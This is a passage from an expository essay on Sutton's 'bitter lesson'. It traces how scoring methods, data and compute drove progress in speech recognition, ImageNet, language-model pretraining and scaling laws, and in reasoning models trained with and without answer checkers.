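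By 1984, IBM's system could recognize 5,000 words almost instantly, as long as the speaker paused between words. This was three years before DARPA's first shared test, so statistical methods could succeed without a public contest. They still needed recordings whose words were known, which IBM made by having people read sentences aloud.

Speech recognition also needed faster computers. When James Baker and his wife Janet worked at IBM in the 1970s, their program took about an hour to decode one sentence with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. In 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, released a program for ordinary desktop computers that took continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The National Research Council traces that product directly to Baker's work from 1971 to 1975. Researchers had had a workable method and score for two decades, and much of the delay was due to slow computers,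 as Sutton's argument predicts.

### ImageNet and the 2012 contest

Early computer vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, or that used SIFT features, hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. The score that helped displace these methods came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton University published in 2009.

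The team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning, and collected candidate pictures for each one from search engines. It paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether each picture matched its category. Several people judged each picture, and difficult categories required more votes because people agree less often about whether a picture shows a Burmese cat than whether it shows a cat. When the team checked a sample of 80 categories, 99.7 percent of the pictures were labeled correctly.

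Li first considered paying students $10 an hour, but she calculated that the work would take 90 years. If that means one person working 2,000 hours a year, the wages alone would have come to about $1.8 million. With online workers, the first 3.2 million pictures took two and a half years. The collection eventually grew to 14 million pictures, and about 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part.

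From 2010 an annual contest used 1.2 million of these pictures for training, in 1,000 categories, and kept the labels of a separate test set secret. A program could make five guesses per picture, and it made an error if none of them matched the label. The winners in 2010 and 2011 relied on hand-designed features and had error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 percent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, later known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, and the runner-up's was 26.2 percent. The team had used some additional ImageNet pictures for training, and without them AlexNet's error rate was 16.4 percent.

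Each label gave the network a graded score. For every picture, the network assigned a probability to each of the 1,000 categories, and training reduced a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct category. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3, and a probability of 0.8 gives 0.22.

AlexNet went through the training pictures about 90 times, making roughly 108 million guesses that had to be scored. At one second each, a person would have needed 30,000 hours, or 15 working years, to score this one network's guesses. Because the pictures were already labelled, two consumer graphics cards could finish the training in less than a week. Other teams then reused the same labels to train thousands of networks.

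### Training with fewer labels

A new language or a new type of image still needed new labels, and transcribing an hour of speech takes a person several hours. Self-supervised learning avoids most of this work by hiding part of the data and scoring the model on how well it identifies what is missing.

In wav2vec 2.0 (2020), Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook trained a network on 53,000 hours of audiobook recordings without transcripts. The network divides a recording into very short pieces, and the training procedure hides about half of them. For each hidden piece, the network picks the original from a set that includes up to 100 wrong pieces from the same recording. Since the recording contains the answer, a computer can score every guess. A short second stage of training on transcribed speech teaches the network which letters go with the sounds it has learned to tell apart.

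With only ten minutes of transcribed speech and help from a language model, wav2vec 2.0 had a word error rate of 4.8 percent on clear recordings and 8.2 percent on harder ones. With 960 hours of transcribed speech, the rates fell to 1.8 and 3.3 percent. Nearly 6,000 times as much transcribed speech reduced errors by about 60 percent, a gain that was useful but small compared with what the network had already learned from sound alone.

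Similar methods worked for images. SimCLR (2020), from Google, trained a network to recognise when two distorted pictures came from the same original. With 1 percent of the ImageNet labels, it made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet did with all of them. The network was also much larger and trained for far longer, so compute had in effect replaced labels. Nottingham counts both wav2vec 2.0 and the Vision Transformer (2020) as cases of the bitter lesson. The Vision Transformer dropped the built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels matter most, and it overtook earlier networks once it had more than 300 million training images. Those images had labels, but Google had generated them automatically from web data, and many were wrong.

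The ImageNet contest ended in 2017, and by 2026 phones routinely transcribe speech and sort photographs, while general-purpose AI models take in sound and pictures along with text. Meta's Omnilingual ASR (2025) extended the wav2vec 2.0 approach to more than 1,600 languages. The remaining difficulties are mostly in conditions that the standard tests represent poorly. Aksënova and Flynn (2021), in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, found that systems with impressive test results still struggled to generalise across uses. People also still build new scores where none exist. *An End-To-End Speech Recognition Model for the North Shaanxi Dialect* needed a new collection of dialect speech before it could report a word error rate.

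### Whether the score came first, and whose knowledge it holds

In both fields a usable score came before the breakthrough. ImageNet's labels were three years old when AlexNet won in 2012, and IBM had its recordings before it had a successful recogniser. But this order doesn't settle whether the scoring reading or the compute-and-data reading is right, because a labelled picture is both data and a means of scoring. Smaller collections of labelled images had existed for years before ImageNet, and Yann LeCun's team had trained a network of the same general type to read handwritten digits in 1989. Researchers already knew how to score an image classifier, and by 2012 they also had many more examples to score it on and graphics cards fast enough to use them.

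Self-supervised learning partly separates the two readings, because it still worked with a huge quantity of data and nearly all the human labels removed. This counts against the idea that people must judge every example, and it fits the compute-and-data view that researchers can usually find some objective. The method still used a score throughout, though, and researchers needed human transcripts to find out whether it had worked.

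The labels are human knowledge, but they come in through the training data, and Sutton objected to knowledge that researchers build in. The people who labelled ImageNet contributed no theory of vision. They could recognise a Burmese cat without being able to explain how. Jelinek sought the same kind of contribution when IBM paid for a large collection of sentences with their grammar marked. He wanted intelligent native speakers rather than linguistic experts to do the marking, and he put quantity ahead of quality. By Sutton's definition, then, systems trained on these labels are general methods. Anna Rogers replies in her ICLR Blogposts essay that systems cannot avoid depending on human knowledge when it is a large part of what they have to model, and a label is this kind of knowledge.

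Human labels also limit what the score can measure, as grandmasters' moves do for a chess program scored on matching them. A recogniser that transcribes a mumbled word more accurately than the human transcriber did is marked wrong. On ImageNet, Karpathy tested himself on 1,500 pictures and had an error rate of 5.1 percent. By 2015 the best network's error rate was 3.6 percent. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues later estimated that about 6 percent of the labels in a standard ImageNet test set were wrong. When error rates are this low, a further drop may partly reflect that a network has become better at predicting the labellers' mistakes.

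## Language-model pretraining, which scores every word but no outcomes

Every leading chatbot begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict each word in an enormous amount of text from the words before it. As with the word counts of IBM's speech group, the answers are already in the text, so nobody has to judge whether it is true or useful. This makes pretraining the hardest case for the view that the bitter lesson depends on scoring outcomes, since it is a very successful general method whose score measures only how well the network predicts what people wrote.

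### The next-word loss

At each position in a text, the network assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Its penalty, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that did come next:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{next word} \mid \text{words so far})$$

If the network gave that word a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. AlexNet's training used the same loss function for its 1,000 picture categories. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all the text.

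Strictly, the network predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a collection of 16.2 billion words, which made 22.9 billion tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. A network that spread its probability evenly over that vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8.

This score is hard to cheat. Suppose that in 100 similar contexts the next word is "port" 60 times and "harbour" 40 times. A network that gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1 instead, its loss falls on "port" but rises so much on "harbour" that the average is 0.98. The average is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies, and the remaining 0.67 comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. Beren, a machine-learning blogger, argued in August 2026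 that only better prediction of the actual next token can reduce this loss. A network can still memorise its training text, so researchers measure the loss on text they have held back.

The score also covers a very wide range of subjects. As Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out, people can put almost any intellectual challenge into text, so one measure applies to chemistry, law and cookery, and nobody has to write a separate checker for each.

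### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of text and found that the loss fell along smooth curves as they added parameters (the network's adjustable internal numbers), text or compute. When parameters and text kept pace with compute, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so doubling the compute lowered the loss by about 3 percent (2<sup>−0.05</sup> ≈ 0.966). The results illustrate Sutton's lesson well because the trend was steady over several orders of magnitude, while the network's shape hardly mattered. Varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect.

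The loss falls slowly as compute grows, though. Forethought calculates that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, and that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much as the model before. Measuring progress by the loss makes it look slower than it was, because part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of the text, which no network can remove. Forethought also grants that GPT-3's writing was plainly better than GPT-2's.

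To estimate the compute for a training run, Kaplan and colleagues counted operations. Running a network on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For N parameters and D tokens, the total is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND$$

DeepMind's language model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Its prediction of each token was scored, which gave it about 32,000 scores for every game result that AlphaZero learned from in chess. A person scoring one prediction a second would need about 194,000 working years. Scoring adds almost no computation to training, because the network has already calculated the probabilities and the computer only has to look up the one for the token that comes next in the text.

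### Why compute and text must grow together

Kaplan and colleagues advised spending extra compute mostly on larger networks. With ten times the compute, they would have made the network 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments, which had used the same training length for networks of every size. They described the loss with this formula:

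$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The next term is the extra loss from using a finite network, and the last is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. Suppose E is 1.7 and each of the other terms is 0.2, for a loss of 2.1. Enlarging the network can remove at most 0.2, so without more text the loss never falls below 1.9.

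Hoffmann and colleagues tested this rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
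| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

Chinchilla outperformed all three other models on a large range of tasks, even though one of them, Megatron-Turing NLG, had used nearly 50 percent more compute. The comparison with Gopher is the fairest because it came from the same company as Chinchilla, and models from different companies differ in other ways too. Other teams have since confirmed that parameters and text should grow at similar rates, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), although better text shifts the balance towards larger networks.

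Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small network trained for longer is cheaper to run than a larger one. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose 70-billion-parameter version reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times Chinchilla's amount. This practice uses up the available text even faster.

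### When the text runs out

Since compute is proportional to model size (N) times the amount of training text (D), and both should grow equally, a hundred times more compute calls for ten times more text. Kushal Chakrabarti argues in an essay debated on Hacker News (*The Bitter Lesson Is Misunderstood*, 2025) that data has therefore become the binding limit. Doubling the number of processors requires about 1.41 times as much text, but he says AI companies have already used nearly all of the internet and "there is no second Internet". In his view, people who read the bitter lesson as advice to buy more processors overlook the need for more text.

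Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that training sets would match the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Trask objects in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that the shortage is of access to data. Leading models train on hundreds of terabytes, while the world has digitised an estimated 180 zettabytes, hundreds of millions of times more. Much of that is presumably video, duplicates and machine records, so the amount of usable private writing must be far smaller.

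When text runs short, the simplest response is to train on the same text again. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which up to about four passes worked nearly as well as fresh text, after which further passes helped less and less until the gains ended at around 40. Repetition also works poorly for large networks. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues trained networks of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens and found that a shortage of text hurt the larger ones more. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues doesn't capture this, because its text term is the same for a network of any size. Hiding random words in the input made the networks memorise less, but this helped only as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

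Rewriting the text works better than repeating it. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) limited small networks to a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. They had a language model rephrase each document or turn it into another form, such as questions and answers. Rewriting was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much text as plain repetition.

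Yu and Xiong needed new scores to get this result. Human text already contains the words a model learns to predict, but the machine-written replacement was useful only after it had been judged. They trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the quality of the writing, faithfulness to the original, and how much the network still had to learn from the new version. A small language model rated quality on 13 criteria. Another model, trained on 10,000 judgements from one of Google's Gemini models, judged the faithfulness of reformatted documents.

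Rewriting also has limits. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports that, across more than a thousand models, the best mixtures contained about 30 percent rephrased text, and rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. The rewriting model was also stronger than the models trained on its output, so it may have passed on knowledge that the original documents lacked.

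On the compute-and-data reading of the bitter lesson, pretraining has run low on data, while on the scoring reading it has run low on scored examples, because each new token of human text provides both a prediction to make and the answer to score it against. Chakrabarti's remedy in the Hacker News discussion combines the two readings. He suggested that if developers can build a source of rewards that a machine can verify, they can produce essentially unlimited data. One reader replied that AlphaZero had already shown this. Another answered that chess has clear rules and a measurable win, and asked what the equivalent would be for language.

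### Sutton and Patel on ground truth

Sutton has a deeper objection than the shortage of text. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that language models have no goal and no ground truth to check what they do against. After a reinforcement learner acts, the reward shows whether the action was good. When a chatbot answers a question, he said, nothing in its setup defines the right thing to say.

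Patel replied that predicting the next token is such a check, because the network predicts what comes next and then updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is an action rather than an event. When a chatbot writes, it chooses the next word, so pretraining has taught it what a person did in a similar situation, not what will happen in response. Patel proposed next-token prediction as the goal, which Sutton also rejected because predicting a token has no influence on which token arrives.

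Patel also described pretraining as "very short-horizon RL", or reinforcement learning in which each guess is a complete episode. The mathematics supports him. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, showed that the direction in which next-word training moves a network's parameters θ is the same as in a reinforcement-learning problem with one-token episodes:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\left[\, r(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(a) \,\right], \qquad r(a) = \begin{cases} 1/p(a) & \text{if } a = x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

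Here x is the token in the text and a is the network's guess. If the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.25, it guesses that token one time in four and gets a reward of 4 when it does. On average, this raises the token's probability exactly as much as the ordinary loss would.

However, the equivalence doesn't address Sutton's main point. A chess program's move changes the position it plays next, but in pretraining the text continues with the writer's word whatever the network predicted, so a prediction has no consequences beyond its own score. The network is also still rewarded for matching the writer's words.

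Both men are partly right. Pretraining has a ground truth, the next word in the document, and a computer can check it perfectly. But that word is only a record of what somebody wrote. If a web page repeats the myth that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, a network gets a lower loss by predicting the myth. In a written record of a chess game, the network is scored on predicting each move the players made, and only the result at the end tests whether it can work out who won. Predicting that result well takes some understanding of chess, which supports Patel's view that models have to learn about the world to predict text.

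Patel also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out by reasoning alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, prepare the bait and process the meat safely. People learn it by imitating their elders, whose methods come from many generations of trial and error. Sutton accepted this account, but he considered imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

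Henrich's example suggests the best defence of the outcome version of the premise. Much writing records what has already passed a test, such as recipes that worked, proofs that other mathematicians checked and programs that ran. People scored those outcomes before writing the text, even though pretraining never does. This defence is partial, because people also wrote down the myths, and the next-word loss gives a true sentence no advantage over a false one. A laboratory also can't get more of this earlier testing by buying processors.

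### Human choices about what to read

People also judge outcomes indirectly when they choose the training text. Kaplan and colleagues collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only those whose links had received at least three points from other users. They treated the points as a rough sign that people had found the page interesting or useful. The collection held about 20 million documents averaging more than 1,100 tokens each, so a few votes that people had cast for their own reasons helped select the text for about a thousand scored predictions.

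These choices matter more as models improve. Beren observes that a network learns its dataset, which is not necessarily what its developers want. When a model is weak, getting better at predicting ordinary web pages also makes it better at mathematics and programming, because the web contains some of both. This connection weakens as the model gets stronger, and most further improvement is in predicting things like gossip and the styles of internet forums. Developers therefore collect more text of the kind they want the model to produce, and pay people to write examples that are rare on the web.

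In her ICLR Blogposts essay, Anna Rogers argues that language models' dependence on human-written text is evidence against the usual view that they prove the bitter lesson. She calls the knowledge in training material a loophole in Sutton's thesis, and argues that scaling made systems depend on it more. A game-playing program can generate its own data for free, choose which situations to practise, and get information of uniform quality. Developers of language models must use what people have already written, and its quality depends on the writers' motives.

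The Chinchilla rule quantifies her argument, since a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much human writing. AlphaZero could use more compute without any. In slides for the ICLR Blogposts track, Rogers adds that synthetic text can teach a model the form of a summary or a question-and-answer pair, but that the facts have to keep coming from people. Yu and Xiong's results are compatible with this, since their rewriting helped networks learn more from documents that people had written, and they penalised rewrites that departed from the source.

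Rogers also points to developers who choose their training text by testing which selection scores best on particular benchmarks. She compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that hundreds of examples now replace each rule. The comparison is a little unfair, because a researcher, unlike a rule-writer, can add examples without knowing what pattern they contain. But it does identify a second score. Benchmarks usually have answer keys, so these developers choose text using a measure of correct answers, which the next-word loss doesn't include.

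Sutton has been less categorical than his remarks about ground truth suggest. In the interview with Patel, he called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, and said that simple general methods had "totally won" and that the success of neural networks at language had surprised and pleased him. By the 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, he was calling language models both a positive and a negative example. He counts them as positive for what has already happened, and as negative partly because he predicts that agents learning from their own experience will overtake them.

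He dismissed synthetic data in the same conversation as "just a big mistake", because any program that generates it is far simpler than the real world. That goes too far, since training on rewritten text has measurably improved small networks. His objection is stronger against the idea that synthetic text could replace new information about the world.

### Which version of the premise pretraining satisfies

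Pretraining meets the version of the premise that requires a computer to be able to calculate the score, since the loss is a simple calculation. It also meets the version that requires scoring to take little human effort, and does so more fully than chess or image recognition did. A computer can score trillions of predictions using text that people had already written for other purposes, with no further human effort. The supply of text limits how many different predictions there are to score, but scoring them has never been the bottleneck.

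Language-model pretraining does not score outcomes. Its loss measures resemblance to human writing, which is like scoring a chess program by how often it picks the grandmaster's move. Chinchilla still answered 67.5 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, though its training had never rewarded correct answers as such. Human-designed grammars and hand-written stores of facts had produced nothing comparable. So a general method can outperform hand-built ones without a score for outcomes, at least where people have already written down most of the knowledge required.

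A narrower claim is still plausible, namely that a system needs a score for outcomes to do better than the people it learned from. The Go network that learned to predict experts' moves lost to the one that learned from whether it won, which is some evidence for this.

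## Reasoning models with and without a checker

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, sometimes over thousands of words, before it answers. Developers make one by training a pretrained model with reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. These models allow something close to a controlled test of the scoring reading, because researchers can remove the checker while keeping the compute the same. In chess and speech recognition, methods, data and computers all changed over the decades, so their effects are hard to separate.

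### What a checker adds to repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a hard problem 1 percent of the time, and its attempts are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of N attempts is right is

$$1 - 0.99^N$$

If a model has a 1 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one right answer is 63 percent for 100 attempts and 99 percent for 500. A model with a perfect checker succeeds at these rates, because the checker finds a right answer whenever there is one. Without a checker, picking an attempt at random succeeds 1 percent of the time, however many attempts there are. Majority voting, which chooses the most common answer, does even worse if some wrong answer comes up more than 1 percent of the time, and that wrong answer wins more reliably as the number of attempts grows.

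Most checkers make mistakes. Suppose one passes every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it passes 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so an accepted answer chosen at random has only a 17 percent chance of being right. Doubling the attempts doubles both numbers and leaves the 17 percent unchanged. If p is the chance that an attempt is right, t the share of right answers that pass, and f the share of wrong answers that pass, then

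$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Extra compute makes the checker more likely to accept something, but it doesn't make the accepted answers more likely to be right. For accepted answers to be right 99 percent of the time, the checker could pass only about one wrong answer in 10,000. Three different checks with a 5 percent error rate each would come close if their errors were independent. Running the same tests three times wouldn't help, because a wrong answer that passes once will normally pass again.

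### Ten thousand attempts at the same problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tried this with real models. Without training the models further, they sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

Extra attempts helped a great deal where a computer could check the answers. SWE-bench Lite contains real faults in open-source software, each with tests that show whether a repair works. A DeepSeek model repaired 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time repaired 43 percent. Several attempts with a weaker model could also cost less than one with a stronger model. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24 percent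 for $39.

Brown and colleagues tested answer selection without a checker on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. When they increased the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 solved at least once rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. They then tried to pick out the right answers without the answer key, using majority voting, a reward model (a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer), and a vote weighted by the reward model's ratings. Over the same increase in attempts, the largest improvement any of these methods made in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

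Both measurements used the same attempts, and so the same compute to generate them. A hundred times more compute gained 15.5 percentage points with a perfect checker and less than 1 point without one. This is some of the clearest evidence for the scoring reading. It also shows that an automatic score that takes little compute isn't enough, because a reward model provides one and still failed to pick out the rare right answers.

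The comparison overstates the benefit of a checker. Nobody has an answer key for an unsolved problem, so coverage on MATH is an upper limit on what a real system could achieve. A model might also reach the right number by luck. But when Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers to easier word problems, they found the reasoning sound in more than 90 percent of them.

Software tests also had faults. For 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same repair could pass the tests one time and fail them another. In a collection of competitive programming problems, 35 of 122 sets of tests rejected a solution known to be correct. A checker that rejects correct answers mostly wastes attempts, since the model can try again, but accepting wrong answers limits how well the model can do, no matter how many attempts it makes.

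### When wrong programs pass the tests

A program's tests cover only some of its possible inputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a task in which a model had to write a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers, and passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

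They measured how often this happens on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has its original tests and a much more thorough set that other researchers added later. The models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. The original tests acted as the checker, and the thorough tests then showed which accepted programs worked.

Weaker models were more likely than stronger ones to write faulty programs that passed the checker. If 80 percent of a weak model's accepted programs work, more attempts won't raise its accuracy above 80 percent, so a stronger model that is right 85 percent of the time on its first attempt stays ahead. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, even with unlimited compute.

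In a second experiment, a working program earned 1 point and a faulty one that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models in the main comparison, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. The best number was low because models usually solve easy tasks within a few attempts. The tasks that remain after many attempts are therefore mostly hard, and a program that finally passes is more likely to be faulty. The effect varied, and for some models the error rate rose slowly enough to justify many more attempts.

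Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, worked out the mathematics for checkers in general. They measure a checker by the share of right answers it passes (t) minus the share of wrong answers it passes (f), which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss. The checker in the worked example scores 0.95, yet most of the answers it accepts are wrong because right answers are rare. On average it accepts its first answer after 1/(pt + (1 − p)f) attempts, or about 17, where p is the share of all answers that are right.

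They also studied how far a system should let its final answers depart from the model's usual mix of answers. As this limit loosens, the system at first falls further behind the best result possible under the limit. It may then catch up if the checker is accurate enough, but eventually its shortfall levels off and loosening the limit further makes no difference. Experiments with three families of models matched this pattern.

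*ScaleBox* (2026), a paper on checking code, applies the same idea to training. It states that the accuracy and scalability of the checker's signal strictly limit what reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can achieve. The sampling experiments support this upper limit, but they can't show how close a given model will get to it.

### Learning from worked solutions or from rewards

A checker can guide training as well as select answers. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compared training with and without one, giving each approach the same number of examples:

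- **Checker-free training** gives the model n correct solutions from an expert and teaches it to imitate them. The expert can be a person, a larger model or a search program.
- **Checker-based training** uses n solutions that the model wrote itself, each with a reward that says how good it is. The model never sees the expert's solutions.

The reward in the analysis favours solutions that are both correct and quick. A model has a budget of H tokens and scores nothing until it reaches the right answer, then 1 point for every token left. If H is 1,000, a solution that reaches the answer after 400 tokens scores about 600, and one that takes 900 tokens scores about 100.

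Setlur and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the two approaches fall short of an expert by amounts that grow differently. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfalls are

$$\text{checker-free: at least } \frac{H}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{checker-based: at most } \frac{H}{n}$$

Suppose the number of training examples n grows in step with H, the compute budget for answering, so that n = H. The checker-free shortfall is then √H, while the checker-based one stays at 1. Raising the budget from 100 to 10,000 therefore raises the checker-free shortfall from 10 to 100.

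The theorem depends on two properties of the model before this training, which Setlur and colleagues call heterogeneity and anti-concentration. Heterogeneity means that the model's solutions vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer. Imitating such a mixture does not separate the habits that made some solutions quick from those that only wasted tokens, but rewards do. Anti-concentration means that the model has a reasonable chance of producing solutions clearly better than its own average, without which the reward would have nothing good to reinforce.

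The lower limit for imitation is a worst case and applies to experts whose solutions aren't too different from the model's own, so it doesn't rule out learning a lot from a much stronger teacher. The name "checker-free" is a little misleading, since the expert's solutions are all correct and something had to establish that. Imitation does badly in this theorem even though someone has already scored the material. This weakens the defence of pretraining on the grounds that human writing records what people have already tested.

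To test the theory, Setlur and colleagues first built a toy problem in which a response is right if it contains a hidden sequence of five tokens. This let them control how varied the model's solutions were. As the budget grew, imitation fell further behind the expert it copied, while reinforcement learning stayed close to the expert for much longer. When they made the solutions less varied, imitation did better than reinforcement learning.

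They then tested Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on MATH, with budgets of 512 to 8,192 tokens. For the checker-free method, they joined several wrong solutions to a right one and trained the model to imitate the whole sequence, so it would learn to try again after a mistake. For the checker-based method, they generated separate solutions and chose the one that a trained checker scored highest. The checker-based method was about eight times more efficient in compute and about six times more efficient in training data. A method with a similar checker also did better than s1, a published model trained to imitate solutions from Google's Gemini, when both used the same amount of compute to answer.

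These larger experiments used the checker to guide a search, because reinforcement learning at the longest budgets would have needed too much compute. They are good evidence that using a checker makes compute more effective, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself. Imitation without a checker still did better on the MATH problems whose solutions varied least.

### Checking an answer found on the web

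Many questions have no answer key but are much easier to check than to answer. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies one example, in which a program has to name a video game from 1992. The clues include a record-book entry for the first game in its series and a Chinese dub of the fifth. Finding the game may take dozens of searches, but checking a suggested title takes only a few.

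The question comes from BrowseComp, a test of web research. On a sample of 100 questions, the Chinese model GLM-4.5 used about 75 searches to reach an answer and only 18 to check one. Zeng and colleagues began with eight attempts per question and a majority vote, which gave 35.7 percent accuracy, and compared two ways to use more compute:

| Use of extra compute | Extra searches per question | Accuracy |
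|---|---|---|
| 24 more attempts, with a majority vote | about 560 | 40.8% |
| Checking the existing eight attempts | about 100 | 45% |

A second model, K2, improved more with about 77 searches spent on checking than with 370 spent on further attempts. In 32 attempts per question, GLM-4.5 answered 67 percent of the questions correctly at least once, so the checker missed many correct answers.

The checker here was the same model with different instructions, and no person supplied a score. It compared each answer with the clues and with web pages, using information that a vote among the attempts ignores. The checker's advantage depends on checking being easier than searching. On an easier test called GAIA, K2 needed 6.2 searches to answer a question and 5.8 to check the answer, so there was little to gain from checking.

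### How far a working checker goes

To improve steadily with added compute, reinforcement learning on checkable problems needs a model that is sometimes right, as well as a good checker. In a common procedure, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, say 16, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training subtracts the group's average from each reward and makes solutions with a positive result more likely. If four of the 16 are right, each right one gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Even with a perfect checker, this happens in 85 percent of groups when the model is right 1 percent of the time.

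Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in October 2025 that this kind of training scales poorly. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, showed scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Using 100 times as much training compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent, while letting the model think for 100 times as long raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. Extending the training trend, Ord calculated that going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much training compute. He estimated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much.

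Ord's explanation is that rewards carry very little information. In pretraining every token has its own score, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens and be scored only on whether the final answer is right. He estimated that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. The early gains required little extra compute because reinforcement learning had started from so little. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

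If this argument is right, a scalable score does not guarantee rapid progress, even on problems like these, whose answers are easy to check. But Ord had to estimate slopes from a few company charts, and his projections assume that training methods and models stay much the same.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the curves directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They trained mainly on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, kept 1,000 aside for testing, and found that accuracy followed an S-shaped curve:

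$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

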